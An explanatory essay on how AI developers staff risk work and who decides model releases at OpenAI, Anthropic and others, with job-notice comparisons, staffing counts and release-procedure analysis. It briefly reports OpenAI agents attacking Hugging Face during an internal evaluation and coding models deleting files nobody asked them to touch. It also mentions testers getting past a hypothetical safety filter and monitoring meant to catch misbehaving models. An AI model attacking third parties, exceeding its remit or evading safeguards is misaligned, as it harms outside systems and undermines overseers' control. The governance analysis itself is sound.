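Companies hire people from several professions to work on AI risk because one person may not have all the necessary skills. For example, an engineer can measure how often a model gives dangerous answers but may need a former detective to identify which answers would help a criminal. Most of these employees produce evidence or advice that other people use to make decisions.

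### How the professions divide the work

Suppose a frontier developer has a new model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Security firms want to use it to repair their customers' systems, but criminals could use it to break in.

A cybersecurity specialist starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI model, how, and how much damage they could cause. The specialist worries most about a small gang that can't write its own attack software and would target hospitals with old computers. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, an undated job notice, describes similar work across many kinds of risk, including biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. Someone in this job would be well placed to spot risks that span more than one area.

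Machine-learning researchers and engineers turn the threat model into an evaluation, a repeatable test with a score. They build 40 practice networks that resemble a hospital's, and the AI model breaks into 26 of them. After they train it to refuse requests to break into networks and add a filter, it breaks into three. OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, also undated, combines testing models and building safeguards in one job. This probably saves time, but the people who build a safeguard also help to judge it.

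Policy analysts write the usage rule, which in this case lets verified security firms ask the model for working attack code and limits everyone else to help with repairs. Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) advertised a similar job. The policy lead deals with regulators and decides how Anthropic should control access to its models' most sensitive hacking abilities. The job doesn't involve writing code, but the policy lead must understand the technical safeguards well enough to base rules on them.

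Some specialists also write rules and design tests. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) calls for deep knowledge of weapons systems, perhaps from working at a company that builds them, and lists machine learning knowledge as a bonus. According to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), Anthropic had 32 openings in July for people to prevent misuse in areas such as explosives, nuclear weapons and financial scams. The company said it named the exact harm in the job title to attract the right candidates. Anthropic also advertised for a manager to lead the teams that set limits in areas such as child safety and election integrity.

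Social scientists and ethicists ask whom a product or rule might hurt. For example, one might point out that requiring users to prove they work for a security firm would deny volunteers who maintain free software help they badly need. The role in Google DeepMind's *Research Strategist, Emerging Impacts Team, DeepMind* involves leading ethics and safety reviews of projects and presenting the results to the company's responsibility and safety council. For a similar post in London, DeepMind (2026) asked for five years of experience working on AI ethics and safety in governance, policy, law or research.

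Lawyers write an opinion on whether the developer may offer the model in each country. Privacy professionals decide how long it may keep records of what customers asked, though investigators would like to keep them for years. An auditor might pick 50 approved security firms and check whether staff verified them. But "audit" in a job description can mean something else. Anthropic wanted someone with at least eight years in audit and compliance to guide it through certification by independent assessors and to write policies, including some on AI safety. This is closer to second-line work than to internal audit, because the person helps prepare what the assessors will examine.

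None of these professions has the power to stop the release. An evaluation can stop it if the company has agreed in advance that a certain score will block it. A usage rule can exclude particular customers without stopping the release. Executives will find it hard to ignore a legal opinion that the release would break the law, but the opinion is still advice. Audit findings often arrive after the launch, so they can improve only the next release.

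### Seven job notices compared

Seven job notices from four companies show what employers ask for and offer. Besides the four above, there are two from Google DeepMind, *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind* and *Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy, DeepMind*, and one from Microsoft, *Principal Technical Program Manager* (2026), for someone to run responsible-AI work in the company's security division. The Anthropic and Microsoft notices appeared between 31 July and 21 August 2026, and the others are undated.

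| Employer and job | Team | Background | Stated responsibility | Annual US pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, risk researcher | Preparedness, in Safety Systems | Four years of research engineering, two in AI safety | Builds tests and safeguards | $295,000–445,000 plus equity |
| OpenAI, threat modeller | Preparedness, in Safety Systems | Threat modelling or risk analysis | Owns the approach to identifying severe risks | $325,000 plus equity |
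| Anthropic, cyber policy lead | Safeguards | Cybersecurity policy, work with the US government | Owns rules on access to hacking abilities | $285,000–330,000 |
| Anthropic, weapons policy manager | Safeguards | Weapons systems | Owns the weapons policy and builds tests | $245,000–285,000 |
| Google DeepMind, research scientist | Frontier Safety Framework | PhD or equivalent, three years of AI safety or governance research | Assesses safeguards and represents risk assessment in launches | $207,000–300,000 plus bonus and equity |
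| Google DeepMind, governance manager | Frontier AI safety and policy | Seven years in public policy, national security or AI | Turns outside standards into launch and compliance practices | $188,000–205,000 plus bonus |
| Microsoft, responsible-AI programme manager | Microsoft Security | Six years in engineering, programme management or similar work | "Accountable" for driving compliance with responsible-AI rules | $142,800–274,800 |

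None of the seven notices names the manager or mentions a power to delay or stop a release. This is only weak evidence that the staff lack such a power, since a company could grant it in an internal policy. Some other notices give more detail about the reporting line. The hire in Anthropic's *Head of Security Risk* reports to the Head of Security Risk & Compliance, and Microsoft's *Technical Program Manager* (2026) places a responsible-AI job in the sub-team that supports the company's work on foundation models.

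The employers often use the word "own", but usually about a policy or a method. Owning the weapons policy, for example, is different from being the risk owner for a model. The Google DeepMind scientist's job comes closest to making a release decision, because it includes judging whether safeguards are adequate for deployment. Business Today (2025) reported that even OpenAI's head of preparedness was to interpret test results so that they "directly inform launch decisions".

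Microsoft's programme manager serves as a Division Lead. Microsoft's published description holds the corporate vice president accountable, but the job notice also makes the Division Lead "accountable" for driving compliance, mainly by advising and influencing other leaders. If a security product broke the rules, the programme manager might have to answer for a launch that only the vice president could have stopped, much like the head of testing in the invented hiring case.

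Companies also place the same expertise in different parts of the organisation. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Biological Safety* works in Safeguards and leads the engineers who build biology tests and filters. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, an expert in biological and chemical risks, works in Intelligence and Investigations, outside the research division. The role requires at least eight years' experience and involves turning test findings into risk judgments and recommended next steps, according to a copy of OpenAI's job notice. A specialist outside research may find it easier to deliver bad news but harder to get a model changed.

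In these seven notices, policy jobs can pay more than research jobs. Anthropic's cyber policy lead could earn more than Google DeepMind's research scientist, at least before bonuses and equity. But within Google DeepMind, the top of the scientist's range is $95,000 above the governance manager's. Pay at banks seems lower. JPMorgan Chase's *AI Governance Lead* offers $104,500 to $205,000, and BMO's *Head, Responsible AI & Governance* (2026) offers $121,600 to $211,800 in Toronto, presumably in Canadian dollars. The jobs differ in seniority and location, and a handful of notices is too few to show what each profession generally earns.

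### What larger samples show

Larger studies of job advertisements suggest that much AI governance work is done under other job titles. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) examined advertisements for American privacy jobs posted on LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. The researchers collected 2,254 advertisements and kept the 1,143 that had a relevant title and explicit privacy duties. They then used software to count particular terms and group the advertisements by theme.

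AI appeared in more than half of the advertisements, including those for legal, compliance and security work. The most common title was privacy counsel, with 59 advertisements, followed by privacy analyst with 48. Only 28 were for privacy engineers. Yener and colleagues conclude that employers often add AI governance to existing privacy jobs and also create some jobs dedicated to it.

The counts are rough, because the researchers did not measure how accurately their software matched terms to meanings. An advertisement might mention AI because the employee will review AI tools, or only because the company sells them. The sample consists of privacy jobs, so it can't show how much AI governance other departments do.

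An older study, *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022), searched LinkedIn, Indeed and SimplyHired every two months for job titles such as "responsible AI lead" and "AI ethicist". It found 79 jobs in companies and non-profits that involved putting AI ethics into practice, and sorted the work into technical and non-technical occupations. The two studies can't show how demand changed, because they searched for different titles.

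Newcomers may find it hard to enter AI safety. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, an undated count of 69 openings at AI safety organisations, found that only 11 gave a minimum number of years' experience, but the median minimum among those was four years. The share of early-career jobs at Anthropic was almost the same. Because the field is so young, employers that want experienced people have to recruit many of them from other professions.

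In early March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising far more sales jobs than research jobs. Sales and related jobs made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up 12% and 7%, according to Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. The research figures include work on making models more capable, so they don't measure safety hiring alone. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that a posting may lead to one hire, ten or none. Epoch AI now archives both companies' postings daily, according to its *Leading AI companies*, and the archive could be used to track safety jobs over a longer period.

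### Shortages in AI governance

Among companies in general, only 10 of the 671 respondents to IAPP's spring 2024 survey expected to need no additional AI governance staff in the next year, and 78% expected to need between one and ten more people. Yet only 8% of organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional at the time. The most likely explanation is that most planned to give the work to existing employees.

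About half of respondents (49%) named a poor understanding of AI inside their organisation as a difficulty, and the same share named a poor understanding of the rules. Fewer named a shortage of qualified AI professionals. The report's chart puts that share at 31%, but its text gives 23.5%, and the IAPP doesn't explain the difference. The IAPP sells a certificate for AI governance professionals, so it has a financial interest in the subject.

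A company's budget affects whom it hires for AI governance. Among organisations that spent less than $100,000 on AI governance, 12% considered the budget sufficient and 6% were recruiting an AI governance professional. Among those that spent more than $5 million, 62% considered it sufficient and 38% were recruiting, though judging by the percentages, this group probably included only about 13 organisations. Larger companies can divide the work among several experts, while smaller ones look for one person who understands AI, law and risk management.

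The survey's published results do not break down AI governance staff by profession, but the IAPP's case studies give some examples. Mastercard's central team has lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists, and it calls in others as needed, such as an intellectual property lawyer. Kroll, a risk consultancy, also uses forensic experts and people who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Understaffed privacy teams are training interested colleagues from other departments and using more contractors and consultants, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This may fill posts quickly, but a newly trained reviewer could struggle to challenge an experienced engineer.

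### How many people work on safety

Few counts of safety staff at frontier developers have been published, and they are hard to compare. In March, the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gave what it called a rough estimate. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the estimate was about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI had two or three. Mentat criticizes the estimate for not defining safety work.

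The figure for OpenAI matches the one Zico Kolter gave in court that spring, though his figure seems to include some people who investigate users. If the estimate is right, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 safety staff between them. But in July, Anthropic told Axios that it employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety. Anthropic may have hired quickly, but it may also have counted the policy and enforcement staff in Safeguards, whom an outsider could easily leave out.

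The share of a company's staff who work on safety depends heavily on which jobs count as safety work. A hypothetical developer with 2,000 employees might have 40 alignment researchers and 30 people who test for dangerous abilities, who together make up 3.5% of its staff. Also counting its 60 safeguards engineers and 50 enforcement analysts raises the share to 9%, and adding its 120 security engineers raises it to 15%.

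Researchers who make models more reliable are the hardest to classify. Stopping a coding model from deleting files that nobody asked it to touch, for example, prevents harm but also makes the product easier to sell. If the imagined developer has 100 such researchers and counts them all, its share rises to 20%. A company that wants to look careful has a reason to count researchers whom a critic would want to leave out.

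A useful count of safety staff would list the teams it includes, give a date, and separate full-time employees from people who spend a few hours a week on the work. It would still not show whether they could get computing time or delay a launch. For example, hiring more researchers would not have solved the Superalignment team's reported shortage of computing power.

### Does background affect influence?

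Technical staff can show a failure to someone who doubts it. In the hacking example, a researcher can let a product manager watch the model break into a practice hospital network, then run the test again after fixing the fault. The ethicist who worries about volunteers losing access has a harder job, because finding out how many would lose it requires customer records that the product team controls, and no engineer can fix the problem by retraining the model.

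Ali and colleagues interviewed ethics workers and found that engineers wanted a fairness score to aim for, so engineers are likely to listen more readily to people who can produce numbers. Companies can also trust numbers over good judgment, as OpenAI did when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

Many people in this field work as go-betweens. Yener and colleagues review research in which privacy engineers carry requirements between lawyers and engineers and teach their colleagues. Google DeepMind wants its governance manager to be a "bridge" between outside regulation and internal safety teams. A go-between can spot a misunderstanding that neither side would notice, but usually depends on both sides for information and on a manager for a decision.

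Expertise doesn't guarantee access to executives either. Yener and colleagues cite a 2020 study of corporate security staff at four Australian organisations, which found that they could advance only so far and had limited influence at executive level. Those staff were not working on AI, so the comparison is loose. Technical skill also didn't protect the jobs of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired.

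Non-technical staff can have more influence than engineers when they control a mandatory procedure. That is why the data scientist in Deng and colleagues' study needed the privacy team and its compulsory form. Lawyers may also gain influence from executives' fear of lawsuits. None of these studies measured whose objections changed products most often, and a senior lawyer may be listened to because of seniority rather than legal training.

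Companies can give non-technical staff better evidence by letting them help test AI systems. At TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, any employee can join the "Purple Team", which tries to make AI systems fail before release, according to an IAPP case study. A customer service worker can then show engineers the exact question that produced a harmful answer. The case study doesn't report whether anyone on the team has delayed a release.

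## Who decides whether a model is released

The work of testers, lawyers and policy analysts may not settle whether to release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a procedure for deciding this when the possible harm is severe. In ordinary cases, the chief executive makes the final decision at OpenAI and shares it with one other officer at Anthropic. The example of a hypothetical AI model shows where other people can influence the decision.

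Suppose a developer plans to release a model in five weeks. The model is unusually good at biology, and vaccine researchers are waiting to use it. The company has three automated tests of whether a model could help someone with a basic scientific background make a known biological weapon. The testers chose a warning score for each test in advance, and the model exceeded it on two. A fuller study with outside biologists would take six weeks. Engineers have built a filter to block dangerous answers, but testers got past it in 3 of 60 attempts. The head of testing wants to wait for the study and a better filter, while the head of product wants to keep the launch date.

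### The procedure at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) appears to be the latest published version, although OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was revising the framework. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

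Staff first put the test results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them. The testers can explain why two warning scores out of three worry them, but they don't decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as a team of internal safety leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study. Test scores alone don't determine the finding, because it also considers how good the tests are.

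In the invented case, a deeper study would delay the launch by at least a week. The group could instead assume that the model is dangerous and go straight to the safeguards. OpenAI has done this before, treating models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. This approach is cautious about the model's abilities, but it makes safety depend much more on the filter.

Staff then write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The three successful attempts to get past the filter go in this report. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest an alternative, such as releasing the model only to verified laboratories. Under the framework, the group's recommendations should be as "targeted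 and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable advice, but in a disagreement over release it will probably help the head of product more than the head of testing.

The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. This person accepts any remaining risk and decides whether to launch. They can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or decide without the group. The group has no power to "filibuster", so it can delay a release only as long as the leadership is willing to wait.

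The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A member who repeatedly recommends delay might reasonably worry about not being reappointed.

The board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above the chief executive, can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary. The framework doesn't require the committee to approve a release in advance. If the chief executive released the invented model on a Monday and the committee objected on Thursday, OpenAI could switch the model off but could not take back instructions a user had already copied.

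The promise not to release a High model without sufficient safeguards is hard to reconcile with the leadership's freedom to reject advice. If the Safety Advisory Group found the filter inadequate but the chief executive found it good enough, the company could still say it had kept its promise, because the chief executive has the authority to accept the remaining risk.

Overruling the group would still leave a record. OpenAI's separate compliance framework bars release if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it requires a written justification informed by the group's recommendations and, where appropriate, by outside experts. OpenAI uses the framework to comply with California law, so the state's attorney general could ask why the justification departed from the group's advice. This gives the advice some weight it would not have under the Preparedness Framework alone.

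### The procedure at Anthropic

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0, took effect in February 2026, and the company had revised it four times by 8 July, when version 3.4 appeared. The main decisions now depend on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers all the models the company has released and some it uses only internally.

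In the first case, the hypothetical model is ready just as a Risk Report is due. Anthropic's own experts assess the risk and draft the report. They have to describe the tests, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The model's usefulness to vaccine researchers would count in its favour here.

Other people in the company then look for weak methods and missing evidence. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to do this. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", so the reviewers may now include people who wrote the draft. The change probably came in April with version 3.1, whose changelog mentions a revision to how Anthropic uses internal feedback and describes the update as mostly clarification. Anthropic (2026), a public page of changes to the policy, describes two other amendments in that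 version and refers to the rest as smaller edits for style and clarity. The new wording may make no difference in practice, but a reviewer who helped write the draft is less likely to notice that the filter test used only 60 attempts.

The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who puts the policy into practice. They make the "ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and about any deployment plans that depend on it. The officer's other duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy and making sure the policy has enough resources.

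The Responsible Scaling Officer therefore has something close to the power to decide on a release, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. If the officer refuses to approve the hypothetical model and the chief executive releases it anyway, the chief executive cannot easily claim to have followed the procedure. But the policy doesn't specify what happens when the two disagree. It also doesn't protect the officer from removal, whereas EU law gives that protection to the head of compliance at a large online platform.

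After approving the report, the two officers must promptly send it, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. At this stage, the board and the trust are informed of the decision but do not make it.

The board and the trust must approve a release when Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the invented model themselves if Anthropic showed that the filter works well enough. But if Anthropic conceded that the filter was weak and argued that two competitors already sold similar models without one, the board and the trust would both have to agree. The policy is somewhat unclear about who decides whether the argument has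 played a "major role", and the two officers have an incentive to describe the filter as the main defence, since they could then approve the model themselves.

OpenAI allows a similar argument with different checks. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Its framework does not require the board to approve the change. Anthropic's rule seems better suited to the problem, because a company under pressure will find "everyone else is doing it" especially convincing.

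The invented model might be ready two months before the next Risk Report. If it is significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company has to publish an analysis of its risks when it releases the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves the deployment. The policy sets out steps for getting internal feedback on Risk Reports and notifying the board and trust, but it doesn't clearly extend those steps to these separate analyses, though Anthropic may follow them anyway.

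Outside reviewers have little power to delay the release. Since April, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, by which time the model could already be on sale. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and trust consider the report. For now, a review is compulsory only if the public version of the report omits important information and the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, so the biology results would not trigger one.

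Ordinary employees at both companies can object, but doing so does not pause a launch. OpenAI lets them request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. Anthropic gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version to the rest of its regular staff. Until July, all regular staff were entitled to the full version. Its employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and if a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

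| Power over the invented model | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Authors of the two reports; Safety Advisory Group; outside experts | Authors of the Risk Report; colleagues who give feedback; outside experts |
| Delay | Safety Advisory Group, until the leadership decides without it | Responsible Scaling Officer, by withholding approval |
| Approve | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if marginal risk is a major part of the case |
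| Overrule | Board | No specific power in the policy, though the board keeps its general authority over the chief executive |

### How firm the promises are

Anthropic's original policy gave its executives less room for judgment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. In version 3.0, the company separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to do the latter alone. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of development.

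That argument may be right, but the change shifts power within the company toward the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. An engineer who wanted a pause could once point to a missing safeguard and argue that the policy required one, but now often has to persuade those two that the overall case for going ahead is weak. Version 3.1 added a reminder that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should, but it doesn't give anyone below them the power to order a pause.

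OpenAI kept a firmer rule for its "Critical" threshold, which covers abilities that could create a new kind of threat. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule became relevant in August 2026. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before, and the company's tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical for cybersecurity.

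OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was pausing internal work with Astra until the work met stricter security controls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the work was still on hold on 18 August, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was Critical. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

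This is fairly good evidence that the framework can influence a decision, but not that the Safety Advisory Group can stop a model, because the announcements attribute the pause to the company as a whole and the attack on Hugging Face would have given any chief executive a reason to be careful.

The episode also exposed a gap in the framework. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. It did not publish a new version in time, so it had to work out what counted as adequate protection when it already had a Critical model it wanted to release. People who set a standard in those circumstances know which model has to pass and roughly how much each extra requirement will cost. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about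 20%. Only senior leaders could have approved an expense of that size, which is one practical reason safety staff cannot make these decisions alone.

The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal evaluation, so a procedure focused on public release would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. If OpenAI makes the September proposal binding, it will have to decide who can stop a training run because the documents are inadequate,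 since the chief executive can hardly read them all.

### Other companies' procedures

Other developers have written shorter procedures, and they differ most in how precisely they identify the people who decide.

G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, set up a Frontier AI Governance Board in its 2025 framework. It is a committee of managers, not a board of directors. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. None of them runs research or sales, so the committee is more independent of the launch date than most. But the framework describes the committee's job as overseeing frontier models and reviewing risk assessments, which is less definite than a power to block a release.

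Under Amazon's 2025 framework, if a model crosses one of the company's critical thresholds, the team that tested it reports to the senior vice president in charge of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the planned safeguards and decide whether to release the model. In the invented case, the head of testing would at least know whom to write to. Only one of the three recipients runs the division that built the model, so one manager could not easily keep the warning from the others.

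Microsoft gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, "or their delegates". They receive the test results and a recommendation that must show, among other things, that the benefits outweigh any remaining risk. Delegation is sensible for a company that reviews thousands of products, but it makes responsibility harder to trace. An executive could pass the decision to a manager who has less power to resist a product division, and an outsider reading the framework would not know this had happened.

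The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. The "appropriate" corporate governance function must find the case adequate, so it can block a release rather than only advise on it. But that phrase could describe a council of senior managers or a small group inside the laboratory, and the two might disagree about whether a filter that fails 3 times in 60 is adequate.

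### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria in a study published in December 2025. The criteria for risk governance cover who makes decisions about risk, who challenges them and who checks that the system works. The median score on these criteria was 20%.

SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 75% on risk governance if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. The gap between that and a typical company's score means that most of what a typical framework lacks already exists in a competitor's. A company would find it hard to argue that these practices are impossible for an AI developer. It might still argue that they don't all fit together, since a company with a strong risk officer may have less need for a separate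 committee.

The study looked for several of the roles in the three lines model: risk owners, a risk committee, a risk officer, a central risk function and internal audit. The frameworks described above provide for these roles unevenly. xAI promised to appoint risk owners but did not name any. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles a risk committee, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does part of a risk officer's job. Neither company's framework sets up an internal audit department or a central function to compare catastrophic risks with the company's other risks. Anthropic does promise to hire an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. That review covers whether the right people approved a model, but not whether their decision was correct.

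The scores measure only what companies have promised in public, so a company could score badly despite having excellent unpublished procedures, or score well while ignoring a fine procedure it had published. Scoring also involves judgment, such as whether a vaguely described committee deserves half the marks or a quarter. The study is now out of date for some companies, because it appeared before Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, the trust's new powers in April and OpenAI's compliance framework in May. Its rough conclusion, that companies describe their tests in far more detail than their chains of decision-making, still fits most of the documents above.

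### Should the chief executive have the last word?

There are good reasons to leave the final decision to the chief executive alone. The chief executive can weigh the vaccine researchers' needs against the risk of misuse, and can find the money or computing power for a better filter. If the model later helps someone make a weapon, it is clear who approved it. Schuett warns that splitting the decision among several people could dilute that responsibility.

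Speed matters for withdrawing a model as well as for launching one. If a newly released model turned out to be far more dangerous than the tests had suggested, a company would want someone who could withdraw it within the hour. The Preparedness Framework includes a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly, in which the chair of the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to work with the leadership on an immediate response.

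The main argument against leaving the decision to the chief executive is commercial pressure. The chief executive answers for revenue and must raise money from investors who compare the company with its competitors. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California alleged that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on that claim. Commercial pressure could affect even a chief executive who sincerely cares about both safety and growth, because they will hear about the cost of a delay from many people every day and may hear about the filter's three failures only once, in a summary.

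At OpenAI, nobody below the chief executive can overrule a decision to release a model, because the people who know most about the danger can only advise. The board can overrule it, if it hears about the problem in time. Anthropic partly addresses this by also requiring its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a release. How much that helps depends on who holds the post. An officer who also leads research, as Jared Kaplan did when he took the job, has some of the same reasons as the chief executive to want the model released.

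Outside assessors don't fill the gap either. OpenAI announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would get deep access to its models and systems. They can publish embarrassing findings, and a chief executive will want to avoid that. But ITPro describes their work as concentrating on whether models behave as intended and whether the company's monitoring would catch them if they didn't. In the first phase, none of the four seems to be responsible for testing whether a novice could use a model to make a weapon.

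A cautious safety reviewer with a full veto may block releases too often, because reviewers get blamed for approving a model that causes harm but seldom get credit for approving one that helps vaccine researchers. The veto would also give the chief executive a strong reason to fill the post with someone agreeable.

A temporary hold looks like a better compromise. A company could let its safety group stop a release for ten working days by stating its objection in writing. The chief executive could still overrule the group, but only after the board's safety committee had received both the objection and the reply. In the invented case, the head of testing would not get the full six-week study, but the engineers would have time to repair the filter and test it on several hundred attempts instead of 60. The directors would also hear about the disagreement while they could still act on it. The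 company would lose at most two weeks of sales, unless the board agreed with the objection.

Such a hold would be open to abuse, and the people entitled to use it would need some protection from executives angered by it. It would also do little good if testers gave the group their results only the day before launch. But it would not require a new kind of institution. Anthropic already sends some decisions to its board and trust for approval, and it could add cases in which its own experts think the safeguards are inadequate.

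## How far responsibility is held at each level in practice

Release procedures cover a few large decisions. Many smaller ones, such as which data to use or whether to leave a test running overnight, never reach a chief executive. The people who make these decisions, or object to them, rarely have all of the duty, power and resources needed to deal with a risk, and someone else may suffer the consequences of a mistake.

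### Many hands and moral crumple zones

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone responsible for the result, even if the result is plainly wrong.

In a well-known case from computing, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several died. The manufacturer had replaced hardware safety locks used in earlier models with software, which had faults. Hospital operators had got used to clearing frequent, cryptic error messages with a keystroke, and the company at first told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Nobody had decided to build a machine that could kill patients, but each of these things contributed to the deaths.

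Thompson did not conclude that nobody was to blame. According to *What's my role?* (2024), his remedies include adding oversight bodies and giving conflicting responsibilities to different organisations or teams. The EU code's separation rule is similar. But adding an overseer also spreads responsibility across more people, so the remedy works only if the overseer can change the decision.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure, in which a person with little control over an automated system is wrongly blamed when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

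In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also found that Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately and supervised its drivers poorly. Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

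Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, but other people had decided how many drivers to put in the car and how closely to supervise them. Those decisions made it more likely that one bored driver's lapse would kill someone.

### Engineers who see harm as someone else's job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI. They came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects on four continents, and all but one were men. They consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought dealing with it was the job of someone outside their team.

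People's views on who was responsible depended on where they worked. Those who made general tools thought that their users decided what happened. One compared the work to making a machine that makes pipe, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing components did not take full responsibility for the components, because others had written them. He also expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client who launched the service had final responsibility.

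The client's side did not necessarily accept responsibility either. A technical lead at a company that built virtual-reality products for defence customers was much closer to the users, but he was glad that programme managers acted as a buffer, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of building software in separate parts so that engineers can work on one part without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but it leads engineers to treat anything outside their part as somebody else's concern.

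The way companies divided work reinforced the habit. One engineer said he didn't think about responsible AI because nobody had given him time to. At another company, engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, although a researcher who talked to customers thought he might have more to contribute. A third participant learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but wished staff had been able to take part in it.

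The engineers are right that someone who publishes a general-purpose tool can't follow what thousands of strangers do with it. But the translation engineer knew things the client did not, such as what data the demonstration used and that nobody had checked it for bias. He could have written this down for the next person without taking responsibility for every possible use. Similarly, Widder and Nafus recommend that developers build on their working relationships with the people next to them in the chain instead of trying to foresee every harm with a checklist.

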